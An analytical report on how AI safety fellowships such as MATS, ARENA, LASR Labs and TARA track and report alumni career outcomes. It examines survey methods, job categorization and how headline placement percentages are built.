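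A participant in the course then joined the discussion and said there was a good chance they would work on capabilities the following year. They would have preferred alignment and were applying to several labs, but had been without full funding for several months because so little money was available. If that continued, they would need a job, and they thought capabilities work was better than quantitative trading or other work outside machine learning. They also thought the organizers had taken reasonable steps to steer people toward alignment. A last-day survey at a more recent edition would probably have recorded this person, accurately, as "applying" for safety roles.

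Another reader thought that even a year would be too short, because people's work in the first year after a course is a poor predictor of their role two or three years later. One of the organizers agreed that much of the information would take time to come in. They said they would change their mind if check-ins a year or more later showed a nontrivial share of alumni in capabilities work, but they did not think this at all likely.

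O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact participants after about six months, around the end of 2023, to ask what they were doing and whether the course had helped them get hired. No results appear to be public, and none of ARENA's reports on later editions includes a follow-up of earlier cohorts, so the prediction about capabilities work has not been publicly tested.

The closest thing to a follow-up is a comment an organizer made about the first ARENA cohort, about a year after it finished. According to the comment, all five full-time participants had gone on to work that the organizer was excited about. The list included internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, research with Owain Evans (who studies the behavior and honesty of language models), an interpretability job at the nonprofit EleutherAI, places in MATS, and a funded independent project. The comment improves on the last-day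 surveys because it covers every full-time participant and was made long after the course ended. But five people is a very small group, the list mixes short internships with jobs, and some people account for more than one item on it.

ARENA clearly hears about some later outcomes. Liza Tennant took part in ARENA 5.0 in spring 2025 and also gave a talk there, as a reinforcement learning specialist with a PhD from University College London. By that September she was a researcher at Google DeepMind and had returned as a guest speaker for ARENA 6.0. Her example and the employers listed in ARENA's call for applicants show that graduates can get such jobs, but not how often they do.

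Other programs have collected outcomes later. MATS followed up with the fellows in its 2024 extension phase about five months after the phase ended. TARA, a 14-week course in the Asia-Pacific region that people can take alongside a full-time job, uses ARENA's curriculum. It tracked 15 of its 2025 graduates and found that nine, or 60 percent, had obtained a fellowship or a safety role within a year. This figure doesn't predict how ARENA's graduates will do, because TARA's students are a different group and it counts only those TARA tracked, but it does show that a small program can collect outcomes a year later.

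ARENA would have an advantage if it did the same, because it already knows what nearly everyone intended on the last day. In the three editions from 5.0 to 7.0, 42 participants said they were actively applying for safety roles. They finished between eight and sixteen months ago, so most should know by now how those applications turned out. Looking up 42 people would take a few hours, and the share who found safety work would show how much weight to give the same answer from eight people at the end of ARENA 8.0.

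## How jobs are sorted into categories

Even when a program knows what its alumni are doing, it has to decide how to categorize each position. A category can describe the employer, the content of the work, or the form of the position (a job, a degree, a grant or unpaid work). Fellowships often mix all of these in one list, with categories such as "PhD student", "independent researcher" and "frontier lab", although one person can easily fit two of them.

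### One person, several labels

The invented alumni in this table show how the labels come apart.

| Alumnus | Employer | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student who studies deception in language models | University | Safety | Degree, with a stipend |
| Researcher on the same topic with a six-month grant | None | Safety | Grant |
| Researcher on the same topic whose grant has run out | None | Safety | Unpaid |
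| Engineer on a lab's alignment team | Frontier lab | Safety | Job |
| Engineer on the same lab's pretraining team | Frontier lab | Capabilities | Job |
| Founder of a start-up that tests AI models | Own company | Safety | Founder, perhaps without pay |

Five of the six do safety work. Four certainly have an income, two work at a frontier lab, and one does safety work at a frontier lab. A program could accurately publish any of these counts, but it would be a mistake to read the number of people doing safety work as the number of safety jobs, because the researcher whose grant has run out has no job.

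Two people could also disagree about how to categorize an alumnus such as Cody Rushing, an undergraduate who works with Redwood Research.

### How often coders agree

University career offices have had the same difficulty with PhD graduates, and some have measured it. In *Applying inter-rater reliability to improve consistency in classifying PhD career outcomes*, Stayart, Brandt and colleagues (2020) tested a scheme in which coders give each graduate three labels. The sector is the kind of employer, such as academia or government. The career type is the general content of the work, such as research, teaching, or something unrelated to science. The job function is a more specific role, such as leading a research group, writing about science or starting a company, which coders choose from more than twenty options.

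Six coders sorted the same 572 records, each with a job title, an employer and a link to a LinkedIn profile or similar page. All six chose the same sector for 77 percent of the records, the same career type for 55 percent, and the same job function for only 36 percent. The team then rewrote the definitions and guidance, and eight coders sorted another 219 records. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.90 for sector, 0.73 for career type and 0.69 for job function. All three scores were higher than in the first round, but job function was still just below the team's minimum of 0.70.

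These coders all worked in career development for PhD scientists, yet they disagreed most about what work people actually do. That is the most important thing for a safety fellowship to get right, but no fellowship appears to have published a test of how often two of its coders agree.

The original university scheme also listed "further training" as a career type alongside research and teaching, so a coder who marked a postdoc as a trainee could not record what the postdoc worked on. Stayart and colleagues had coders record the work under career type and the temporary training post under job function. *Making strides in doctoral-level career outcomes reporting* (Collins, Layton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 schemes, including one from the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences that avoids the problem by recording sector, level of position (trainee, support staff, upper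 management and so on) and duties separately. The review found no two schemes with fully equivalent categories, so the shares of alumni in "AI safety" that different fellowships report may not be comparable.

Careful sorting takes little time. In the second round of the university test, coders averaged 1 minute and 40 seconds per record. MATS had trained 446 fellows by its call for Summer 2026. At that rate, once someone had collected the fellows' job titles, one person could give them three labels each in a little over 12 hours, and a second person could do the same independently as a check.

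### The Spring 2024 extension

MATS ran into these problems when it followed up with the 36 fellows in its April to July 2024 extension phase. About five months after the phase ended, 18 of them answered a survey or gave interviews. MATS reported the results as percentages in its retrospective, and the table converts them to numbers of people.

| Work on AI safety | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
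| Full-time | 61% | 11 |
| Some safety-related work | 22% | 4 |
| None | 17% | 3 |

These rows describe the content of the work and add up to 18. MATS also listed where the fellows had gone, once in the retrospective's summary and once in its body. The two lists differ, and both mix employers with types of position.

| Destination | Summary | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 | 6 |
| PhD | 4 | 4 |
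| Technical safety organization | 1 | no figure |
| Established organization | no figure | about 3 |
| Building skills in industry, outside safety | 1 | no figure |
| No employment | 3 | 3 |
| Co-founded an organization | 1, mentioned separately | 1 |

The percentages in the summary cover 15 of the 18 people, or 16 with the founder, while those in the body cover 17. MATS gave 6 percent for organizations in one place and about 17 percent in the other, and did not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that "technical safety organization" depends on the content of the work, while "established organization" depends only on the employer. One fellow had joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety, and would fit only the wider category, "established organization".

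In the two tables, three of the 18 fellows did no safety work and three had no employment, but these were not necessarily the same people. Besides the three without employment, at least one fellow worked in industry outside safety, so at least four had no safety position. Since only three did no safety work, at least one of those four must have done some safety work on the side or without pay.

Half of the 36 fellows did not answer, so the share working full-time on safety could be anywhere from 31 to 81 percent, and the share without employment from 8 to 58 percent. MATS acknowledged the small sample and possible response bias, but said the results matched its staff's impressions.

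### Plans against outcomes

Near the end of the extension, 16 fellows, most of them in London, told MATS what they wanted to do next. MATS later compared plans with outcomes where it had both, and described four clear matches. One fellow had planned to start an organization and co-founded Decode Research. Two had planned to enter or continue a PhD and did so. One had aimed to join a safety organization and got a job there, which the fellow thought "probably only happened because of MATS".

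MATS wrote that most fellows had aimed to join a frontier lab, but it found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Several had tried and failed, and at least one who had hoped for a lab job was unemployed. One fellow took a technical role outside safety at a lab. That job is a lab placement if jobs are sorted by employer, but a move out of safety if they are sorted by the content of the work. MATS mentioned the case but did not count it as a clear success.

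MATS had also sorted the fellows' plans loosely. It reported that almost all of them hoped to join an existing safety organization, about 43 percent as their first choice and 56 percent as their second, but said these choices included technical roles in capabilities and general engineering. A fellow who wanted to work on capabilities could therefore be counted as aiming for a safety organization. Categories this broad make it hard to tell how often plans matched outcomes.

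### What counts as employment

The retrospective defined employment as "any paid position whether in a company, academia or other program" that gave a fellow an income and professional engagement. Because this definition concerns only the form of the position, it includes fellows who took capabilities jobs or moved to another fellowship, but excludes anyone who works on safety full time without pay.

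MATS called the three cases of unemployment a partial failure of its offboarding, the help it gives departing fellows. It noted that there are fewer safety positions than researchers who want them, and that it could not guarantee anyone a job. But it saw a lack of money and colleagues as a serious risk to people's well-being and later work. The common causes it listed were a lack of backup plans, trouble moving from a supervised program into industry, and gaps in skill or experience. It proposed more career coaching and earlier attention to fellows at risk, such as those with visa problems.

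MATS could make this useful finding only because it had recorded employment separately from safety work. If it had asked only whether people were working on safety, an unemployed fellow who continued a research project at home might have counted as a success.

### Independent researchers

Independent researchers were the largest group in the extension follow-up, at 6 of 18, and made up 21 of the 72 respondents to the 2024 alumni survey. The label describes the form of the position, and fellows could acquire it without changing their work. To enter the extension, they had to find their own funding, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on AI risk. Nearly half then worked remotely. If one of them won another grant in August 2024 and continued the same project from the same place, only MATS's support and the fellow's job category would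 have changed.

When a grant ends, a researcher may go on writing the same paper with no income and so become unemployed under MATS's definition. MATS listed the six independent researchers separately from the three people without employment, so the six presumably had some income, but it did not report how long their money would last. Some participants had chosen independent research as a career, while others were doing it until they found a permanent job. Most of the fellows who were considering independent research had worried about how stable it was.

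The university scheme doesn't solve this. Its coders put freelancers under the field in which they work, so self-employment disappears from the results, as Stayart and colleagues acknowledged. They suggested adding a yes-or-no field for it. Under the same rule, a fellowship would put all six independent researchers under safety research, which describes their work correctly but hides how insecure their positions were. A program could easily also record the funder and the date the funding ends.

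### PhD students

A PhD is both study and research, so a program can count it as an outcome or as preparation for one. Four of the 18 fellows were doing PhDs, and MATS did not state whether it counted them as working full-time on safety. Eleven fellows worked full-time on safety, but the six independent researchers, the founder and the person at a technical safety organization account for at most eight of them. At least three of the 11 must therefore have been doing something else, probably PhDs.

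Counting a university position as AI safety work would be reasonable for a student whose thesis is on AI safety, but wrong for someone like the respondent to the 2024 survey who had a postdoc on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. The category "University" covers both, so the record also needs the research topic. Stayart and colleagues record law students this way, with the university as the sector, further training as the career type and law as the job function.

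They also recommend that an institution leave postdocs under further training if it does not collect job function, because it would otherwise undercount people in temporary positions. A fellowship with a single list of destinations faces the same choice with PhDs. If it counts them as safety jobs, it raises its placement share by including people who will be looking for a job in a few years.

Whether a PhD is new also matters. When MATS compared plans with outcomes, it counted both entering and continuing a PhD program as a success. But a student who returns to the program they left for MATS had that position before the fellowship, like the ARENA participants whose offers predated the course.

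### Founders

Most categories describe what someone is doing now, but founding an organization is an event. In its Summer 2026 call, MATS gave the share of alumni who work in safety or security, then said that around 10 percent had co-founded AI safety start-ups. Adding the two percentages would probably count most of the founders twice, since people who run a safety start-up also work in safety.

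MATS has also changed the wording of its founder figure. In its earlier call for MATS 9.0, it reported that 10 percent of alumni who had finished before 2025 had co-founded start-ups that were still active. The Summer 2026 call leaves out the word "active", so a founder whose company has closed, or who has left to work elsewhere, can still count. Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy and now works at the AI Futures Project, would count as a founder under the new wording but as an employee under the old.

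The university scheme defines founders more strictly. An entrepreneur must have founded or co-founded the business and employ at least one other person, so a chief executive who joined an established company later does not count. Stayart and colleagues had to add more guidance on entrepreneurs after their second round of coding. A fellowship would also need a rule for pay, because a founder who has not yet raised money has no income and would count as unemployed under the definition MATS used for the extension.

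This group is likely to grow. For Autumn 2026, MATS opened a track in founding and field-building, the work of bringing people and money into a field. An alumnus of this track who starts a training course will be doing what the program intended, but not safety research. A biosecurity track that began at the same time raises a similar question about what counts as AI safety, as did one participant's plans at ARENA 8.0.

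### Lab staff

For people at frontier labs, the employer is easy to find but reveals little about their work. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS had alumni categorize their own jobs. Those on lab safety teams generally chose alignment or control. Someone whose job combined alignment with pretraining chose capabilities, though another person with the same job could reasonably have chosen alignment.

Programs can check some of these answers against alumni's positions and employers. The University of British Columbia did this with its PhD graduates' survey answers and corrected those that did not fit its definitions, according to Collins and colleagues. But lab staff's job titles often don't show whether they do safety work, so a program could instead ask how they divide their time. The university's coders eventually separated administrators from other managers by what takes up at least half of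 their working hours, and a fellowship could use the same test for safety work.

Some jobs would still be hard to classify. Labs employ people to build safety measures into products, and these people have to reduce harmful answers without making a model worse at following instructions or writing code. They may work only on safety and still help make the product more useful.

People also disagree about whether the content of the work should determine a job's category. In the discussion under Coefficient Giving's essay on capacity building, one reader worried that training programs feed people into capabilities work. A second reader replied with a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, lowering the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. Using the 2024 survey and excluding independent researchers, the second reader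 also calculated that there were about 3 people in capabilities for every 100 in safety.

In early 2026, a commenter who apparently works for MATS (they referred to "our alumni") gave a less favorable ratio. They said the program's long-term career data show eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. That puts one in nine in capabilities, compared with one in 36 in the reader's calculation. Part of the difference may be real, because the later data presumably cover more people and more years. Part may come from how MATS sorted the lab jobs, which the commenter did not explain. The commenter also thought that one additional safety researcher might make up for as many as 100 additional capabilities researchers, in which case a few doubtful classifications would hardly matter.

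Others in the discussion would reject the sorting altogether. One argued that making today's models behave well could speed up AI development without solving the harder problem of controlling much more capable systems. Another would judge a program by whether it sends people to places where the incentives favor building more powerful AI. By that standard, a safety researcher at OpenAI would be classed with the capabilities staff because of their employer. Better categories can't resolve this disagreement, but a program can publish both the number of alumni at frontier labs in any role and the number there in safety roles, so that each side has the figure it needs.

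### The alumni survey of 2025

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people replied. An unsigned online analysis of MATS admissions includes a breakdown of their employers. Someone in or close to the program probably produced the analysis, because it uses application records and mentor evaluations that outsiders would not normally have, but no page on MATS's own site appears to confirm this. The analysis is also inconsistent about dates. Its front page, *MATS fellow selection*, is dated 10 May 2026 and describes the Summer 2026 cohort as having just started, while its survey page describes the cohort as having already run. The program did not begin until June.

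The breakdown covers the 106 respondents whose most recent cohort was MATS 4.0 or later. A number such as 8.1 refers to the extension phase after a cohort. The head counts below are the whole numbers that match the percentages in the analysis.

| Latest cohort | Respondents | "AI safety org" | "Frontier lab" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 5.0 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 5.1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6.0 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
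| 6.1 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 7.0 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 7.1 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| 8.0 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| 8.1 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| All | 106 | 101 | 86 |

The two employer columns add up to 187 for 106 people, so at least 81 people are counted in both. If a safety organization here means a nonprofit or a specialist company, nearly all of those 81 are counted in a column where they don't belong. If it includes the safety teams of frontier labs, the overlap makes sense, but then the table doesn't show how many people work at independent safety organizations.

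The lab column is hard to believe under any definition. It puts 81 percent of respondents at frontier labs, including 13 of the 15 from MATS 8.0, whose main program was still running or had just ended when MATS sent the survey. The 81 percent also includes all 18 respondents from the extension that followed, who would normally still have been doing research with MATS. One possible explanation is that the column counts the employers of the fellows' mentors.

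The written conclusions don't match the table either. They give the share at safety organizations as "50–80%+", but the cohort figures range from 83 to 100 percent. They also list professional connections and a stronger résumé as the benefits that alumni credited most to MATS, but the most common answer, chosen by 32 people, was better research or technical skill.

Counting blank answers as "no" is riskier for a question about employers, because an independent researcher with no employer might correctly leave it blank. In this table the rule matters little for safety organizations, where only five of the 106 people have a "no", but it could matter more for labs, where 20 do.

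The cohorts are also too small to compare. One person changes the result by 5 percentage points in the largest group and by 25 in the smallest, the Spring 2024 extension. All four respondents from that extension are listed as working both at a safety organization and at a frontier lab. When MATS followed up 18 people from the extension at the end of 2024, it found only one who had joined a frontier lab, in a role outside safety. The four may have found lab jobs after that follow-up, or the column may be wrong. MATS could settle this by publishing the exact wording of the employer question and the number of people who gave each combination of answers.

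## The MATS figure of 80 percent and how such a percentage is built

The 123 people who answered the 2025 survey are a minority of MATS's alumni, but the placement figure MATS quotes most often covers several hundred people. Starting in 2025, MATS told applicants that 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and in August 2026 it lowered the figure to 75 percent. MATS has worded the claim in several ways, and leaving out one phrase can change the number of people covered by more than a hundred.

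### The claim and its wordings

In its call for MATS 9.0, which closed on 2 October 2025, MATS wrote that 80 percent of alumni "who graduated before 2025" were working on AI safety or security. They included more than 200 people at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND (a policy research institute), Redwood Research, METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do) and Apollo Research. MATS also wrote that 10 percent of all pre-2025 graduates had co-founded active start-ups.

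For Summer 2026, MATS used two wordings. Eric Dhan, a MATS staff member, kept the 2025 cut-off in an email to an academic mailing list, as did MATS (2025) in a nearly identical email on 22 December. On the Effective Altruism Forum, MATS gave a total of 446 fellows and shortly afterwards wrote that about 80 percent of alumni now worked directly in the field.

In May 2026, MATS restored the graduation cut-off in its call for Autumn 2026, but its mid-2026 homepage, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, shows the 80 percent without it. In its call for Winter 2027, published in August, MATS moved the cut-off forward by a year and lowered the share to 75 percent of alumni who graduated before 2026. The early September homepage, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, shows the new share, again without a cut-off.

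### From percentages to people

MATS gives no head count for any of these shares, but its other figures can be used to estimate one. It counted 213 scholars in its first five programs, the last of which ended in spring 2024. Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, gave the size of the next cohort, Summer 2024, as 90 in a forum comment collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. That makes 303 people by the end of 2024. Adding the later cohorts to the 157 alumni implied by the 2024 survey gives 310, and the difference may be people who attended twice.

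For the newer cut-off, the total of 446 fellows from the Summer 2026 call is a good estimate of how many people had finished the main program before 2026. The table applies each percentage to the group that MATS named.

| Where MATS made the claim | Share | Group named | Size of group | People implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS 9.0 call, 2025 | 80% | graduated before 2025 | about 303 | 242 |
| Summer 2026 emails | 80% | graduated before 2025 | about 303 | 242 |
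| Summer 2026 forum post | about 80% | alumni | 446 | 357 |
| Autumn 2026 call | 80% | graduated before 2025 | about 303 | 242 |
| Homepage, mid-2026 | 80% | alumni | 527 | 422 |
| Winter 2027 call | 75% | graduated before 2026 | about 446 | 335 |
| Homepage, September 2026 | 75% | alumni | 631 | 473 |

The MATS 9.0 call and the Autumn 2026 call about eight months later give the same share, cut-off and founder figure. MATS may have recounted and got the same result, but it more likely reused the earlier count.

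The claim of more than 200 people at organizations is plausible, since it fits within the 242 alumni who did safety work. It leaves at most 42 who did that work some other way, such as on an independent grant. That is a smaller share than in the 2024 survey, where 21 of the 56 alignment researchers worked independently. Many of those 21 may have found jobs by 2025. MATS may also have included universities under "and more", in which case PhD students are among the 200. If the claim is right, about two thirds of the 303 graduates were at an organization.

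The same claim helps clarify what MATS means by "graduated", which it does not define. The word could mean finishing the main program or finishing the extension as well. If MATS had left out the whole Summer 2024 cohort because its members were still in the extension, the group would be 213 people, and 80 percent of that is 170. For 80 percent to be more than 200 people, there must have been at least 250 graduates, so MATS must have included at least 37 of the 90 fellows from that summer. It therefore probably counts people as graduates once they finish the main program.

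Ten percent of 303 is about 30 founders. The figure counts people, so three alumni who start one company count as three. In its two most recent calls, MATS also lists more than 30 "initiatives" founded by alumni, which may include projects that are not companies. The two counts are close only by chance. Those calls again use the word "active", which the Summer 2026 forum post had dropped. The Winter 2027 call doesn't give the 10 percent its own cut-off, so it could mean about 45 founders among the alumni who graduated before 2026 or 63 among all 631.

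### Why MATS leaves out recent cohorts

MATS has not explained the cut-off, but there is a reason for it in the program's own figures. At the time of the MATS 9.0 call, 75 of the 98 fellows from Summer 2025 were continuing into the extension. If MATS had counted the extension as a job in AI safety, that cohort's placement share would have been at least about 77 percent while those 75 fellows were still in the program. If it had not, the share could have been at most about 23 percent. Neither figure would have shown where the 75 worked after leaving MATS.

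Even people who have left the program need time to find work, as MATS found when it followed up the Spring 2024 extension.

Recent cohorts have a large effect because they are big. When a program pools several cohorts, the overall share is an average weighted by size:

share = (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …)

Here *n* is the number of people in a cohort and *p* is the share of them in safety work. Summer 2025 had 98 fellows and Summer 2022 had 31, so the later cohort counts about three times as much.

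Without the cut-off, the sentence in the Summer 2026 forum post literally means that 80 percent of all 446 fellows work in safety. The 75 people in the extension would normally still have been there that winter. Without them, 371 fellows remain, of whom 303 had graduated before 2025 and 68 had not. Even if all 68 worked in safety, along with 242 of the older group, the total would be 310, or 70 percent of 446. The post can be literally true only if MATS counted its own extension fellows as working in safety. More likely, someone dropped the cut-off when shortening the sentence for the post.

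The September homepage uses a broader count of 631 researchers, which includes everyone who has taken part. MATS's total had risen by 104 since May, mostly through the Summer 2026 cohort, whose program was just ending. Many of the 81 people added between the Summer and Autumn 2026 calls were probably in an extension, since MATS says more than 80 percent of fellows receive one. Multiplying the two numbers on the page gives 473 people in safety careers, 138 more than the Winter 2027 call supports.

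### From 80 to 75 percent

The share fell, but by the estimates above, the number of alumni working in safety rose by 93, from 242 under the old cut-off to 335 under the new one. The new cut-off added about 143 graduates from 2025 to the group.

If the older alumni are still at 80 percent, then about 65 percent of the newer ones work in safety. But the newer alumni could equally be at 80 percent while the older ones have slipped to about 73 percent, which would mean that about 22 people left the field or lost their positions. A program would respond to the first case by helping recent graduates find work, or by waiting, and to the second by finding out why experienced people leave. MATS may also have changed how it sorts jobs. It could show which explanation is right by publishing the share for each cohort.

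The timing gives some support to the first explanation. When MATS published its 9.0 call, the latest cohort in the figure had finished the main program about a year earlier. By the Autumn 2026 call the gap was nearly two years, because the cut-off had not changed. In the Winter 2027 call it was back to about a year, and Summer 2025 fellows who took a six-month extension had been out of MATS for only about half that time. The 65 percent estimate is also sensitive to rounding. If MATS rounded both shares to the nearest whole percent, the newer group's share could be anywhere from 62 to 67 percent, and if it rounded to the nearest five, the range would be much wider.

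### How MATS learned the outcomes

None of the calls contains a method. The best clue is Kidd's reply under the 2024 survey, in which he promised that MATS would share the results of its separate research into where each alumnus worked. In another comment, he mentioned a "next alumni impact evaluation" with longer-term data on more people. Two years after the survey, MATS staff were still describing an updated impact analysis as work in progress. As of October 2026, neither a method nor a breakdown by employer appears to be public.

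Interviews have not filled the gap. The podcast host Nathan Labenz opened The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, his January 2026 conversation with Kidd, by saying that MATS had 446 alumni "working at nearly every AI safety organization you can name". This describes the range of employers and gives no number for any of them. (Labenz disclosed that he has donated to MATS and that MATS sponsors the podcast.)

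Survey responses alone cannot account for the more than 200 people at organizations. The 2024 survey had 72 respondents and the one that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025 had 123, which makes at most 195 people, and many of the 2025 respondents had graduated after the cut-off. MATS must have used other information, probably by looking people up, since Kidd had said that staff were doing this.

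The closest thing to a breakdown of alumni careers is a ratio of eight alumni in safety roles to one in capabilities, which a commenter took from MATS's long-term career data. If the ratio describes the same people as the 80 percent figure, 10 percent work on capabilities and only 10 percent do anything else, including unemployment, PhDs on other topics and ordinary software jobs. In the 2024 survey, about 21 percent of respondents were in that last group. The ratio and the 80 percent figure may well come from different groups or use different categories.

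MATS's job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026) describes the organization's understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will decide what data on careers and research MATS collects and how often, and will bring together older records spread across its selection systems. MATS plans to collect data automatically, supplement them by asking fellows, mentors and research managers, and have a random sample of informed evaluators review them. MATS would have less need for this work if it had a well-documented count behind its 75 percent, so the published figure probably rests on something less systematic.

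### Tracing alumni through public profiles

Public-profile tracing is simple in outline:

1. The program lists everyone who started, marks who finished and when, and merges the entries of people who attended twice.
2. A researcher looks for each person's LinkedIn page, personal site, entry on an employer's staff page or recent papers. Because people share names, the researcher checks that the profile mentions the program or matches the person's application.
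3. The researcher copies the current employer, the job title and the start date.
4. The researcher decides whether the work is safety work. At a specialist safety nonprofit the employer may be enough. At a frontier lab the researcher needs evidence about the person's team, such as a paper or a description of the job, and otherwise marks the entry as unclear.
5. The researcher records the date of the search and the latest sign that the profile was up to date.

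Each step after the first can go wrong, as the alumni profiles on MATS's own homepage show. Robert Krzyzanowski's profile is headed with the name of an organization, Poseidon Research, but in the text he describes himself as an independent researcher. Jay Bailey's is headed Arcadia Impact, but the text describes him as a former employee of the UK AI Security Institute who is "now looking to contribute to technical AI safety". In both cases, the heading and the text may both be true, or one may be out of date. Another profile describes research that will continue "into the fall" without naming the year. A researcher who copied only the headings would record a job for all three.

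Outdated profiles can inflate the share of alumni counted as working on AI safety, since someone may still call themselves an independent safety researcher months after their grant ran out. They can also lower it, since someone who just started at a safety nonprofit may not have updated LinkedIn.

Job titles are hardest to interpret at the labs. The homepage lists Dan Valentine as a "Member of Technical Staff" at Anthropic, and only the next sentence, about alignment research and methods for supervising AI systems, shows that he works on safety. An alumnus in the 2024 survey was about to join an alignment team at the same company under the same title. A LinkedIn page often gives the title without such a description. MATS plans to ask mentors, who could help because many of them work at the labs and know which team a former fellow joined.

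Some alumni can't be found, perhaps because they have a common name, avoid social media, or work in a part of government that doesn't publish staff lists. Others have left the field, and nothing they do now connects them to it. Safety researchers tend to publish under their own names and appear on small organizations' staff pages, so they are probably easier to trace than alumni who went elsewhere.

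Even so, tracing mostly avoids the problem that weakened the 2024 survey, because alumni don't have to respond. Someone who is disappointed with the program and ignores its emails still has a profile. A person who can't be found affects the result in the same way as a missing survey answer, so if a program traces 94 percent of its alumni, the worst-case bounds are 6 points apart. Those bounds don't account for people whom the researcher found but put in the wrong category.

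### An invented cohort

Choices about categories, denominators and methods are easiest to compare when the true outcomes are known, so this example uses an invented cohort. One hundred people start and 96 finish. A year later, the 96 are doing the following.

| Position | People |
|---|---|
| Safety role at a frontier lab | 20 |
| Other role at a frontier lab | 8 |
| Safety nonprofit | 22 |
| Government, on AI safety | 4 |
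| PhD on AI safety | 10 |
| PhD on another topic | 6 |
| Independent safety research | 12 |
| Further fellowship in AI safety | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 8 |

The strictest reasonable count includes only the 46 people who hold jobs in safety at an organization. Each row of the next table adds another group to the ones above it.

| What counts as a placement | People | Share of starters | Share of finishers |
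|---|---|---|---|
| Safety jobs at labs, nonprofits and in government | 46 | 46% | 48% |
| Also safety PhDs | 56 | 56% | 58% |
| Also independent researchers | 68 | 68% | 71% |
| Also further fellowships | 74 | 74% | 77% |
| Also all other lab staff | 82 | 82% | 85% |

In this cohort, counting everyone who started instead of only those who finished changes the result by two or three percentage points, because only four people left early. The definition of a placement matters far more, since the top and bottom rows differ by 37 points among finishers. MATS's phrase "working in AI safety/security" fits the first four rows equally well. A program that classified lab jobs by employer alone could end up using the fifth row's definition without intending to.

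The denominator has a larger effect when a program leaves out a whole kind of alumnus. Suppose it excludes the 22 people who are doing PhDs or further fellowships, on the grounds that their careers haven't started. The share of alumni in safety jobs then rises from 48 percent of all finishers to 62 percent of the remaining 74, though the number in those jobs is still 46. MATS's cut-off for recent cohorts works on the same principle, and it is fair as long as the cut-off is reported with the percentage.

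Now suppose the program doesn't know the true share and sends a survey, using the fourth row's definition. Sixty of the 96 finishers reply, and 54 of them do safety work, so the program reports 90 percent. The true share is 77 percent. Even though the replies are truthful and counted correctly, the reported figure is 13 points too high because 54 of the 74 people in safety work replied (73 percent), but only 6 of the other 22 did (27 percent). The true share does fall within the worst-case bounds of 56 and 94 percent.

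If the program traces people instead, it might find 90 of the 96, of whom 70 work in safety and 20 do not. Suppose the researcher also mistakes four of the eight other lab staff for safety researchers because their titles are vague. The program now counts 74 people in safety work, which is 82 percent of the 90 people it found and 77 percent of all 96 finishers. The 77 percent is correct, but only because the four people wrongly included make up for the four in safety work whom the program failed to find. No check of the percentage would reveal these mistakes, but a check of individual records would reveal them quickly.

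A program could avoid most of this ambiguity by writing, "One year after the program, 74 of the 96 people who finished had a safety job, a safety PhD, a research grant or a place on another fellowship, according to their public profiles." This is longer than "77 percent of alumni work in AI safety", and it still doesn't list the 46 jobs at organizations separately, but a reader who wants that number would know to ask for it.

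## What other research and policy fellowships publish

Most other fellowships report on their alumni as MATS does, in a sentence or two of a call for applications. Six of them give a percentage: LASR Labs, TARA, the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Astra Fellowship, the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress. The figures range from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the programs count as an outcome.

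### Independent technical programs

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) runs a 13-week full-time program in which teams of three or four write an academic-style paper with a supervisor. In its call for the winter 2027 cohort, LASR Labs wrote that 90 percent of alumni from previous cohorts "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". The employers it named include the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, the EU's AI Act office, a team at OpenAI that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Coefficient Giving. Its category of AI safety and security work therefore includes jobs at regulators and grantmakers as well as research jobs.

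LASR gave no head count, date or method for the percentage. The figure covers alumni who have "gone on" to work in safety, which includes someone who took a safety job after the program and left it a year later. People who leave the field stay in this count, but they would drop out of a count of alumni who work in the field now, such as MATS's.

LASR Labs first published its 90 percent figure in 2025. Its call for the summer 2025 cohort named employers but gave no percentage, and added that "many more" alumni had continued working with their supervisors or were doing safety research in PhD programs. A call that closed that October put the 90 percent before the employers and kept "many more" after them. The remaining tenth of alumni is too few to be "many more", so the 90 percent probably includes the PhD students and the people who stayed with their supervisors. LASR Labs gave the same figure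 for summer 2026 and winter 2027. The people it recruited in autumn 2025 have presumably finished since then, so either they did about as well as earlier alumni or LASR has not recounted.

TARA, the part-time course in the Asia-Pacific region that uses ARENA's curriculum, has published much more detail. Its first course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, with a full day of teaching every Saturday. According to TARA, 46 people applied, 21 started and 19 finished, and all 19 answered the final survey. When the organizers wrote their report, one participant had accepted a place on a research program and three others had part-time safety roles, which the organizers credited to the participants' course projects. Those four people were 21 percent of those who finished and 19 percent of those who started.

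Twenty-one percent would be a poor result for MATS, but TARA is for people who can't pause a job or degree or leave their families for months. Two common measures would misrepresent its results. Counting everyone with a paid position or a university place would give close to 100 percent, because most participants never gave theirs up. Counting only full-time safety jobs would apparently give zero, and would leave out a software engineer who now spends a day a week on safety research, which is roughly what the course was meant to achieve.

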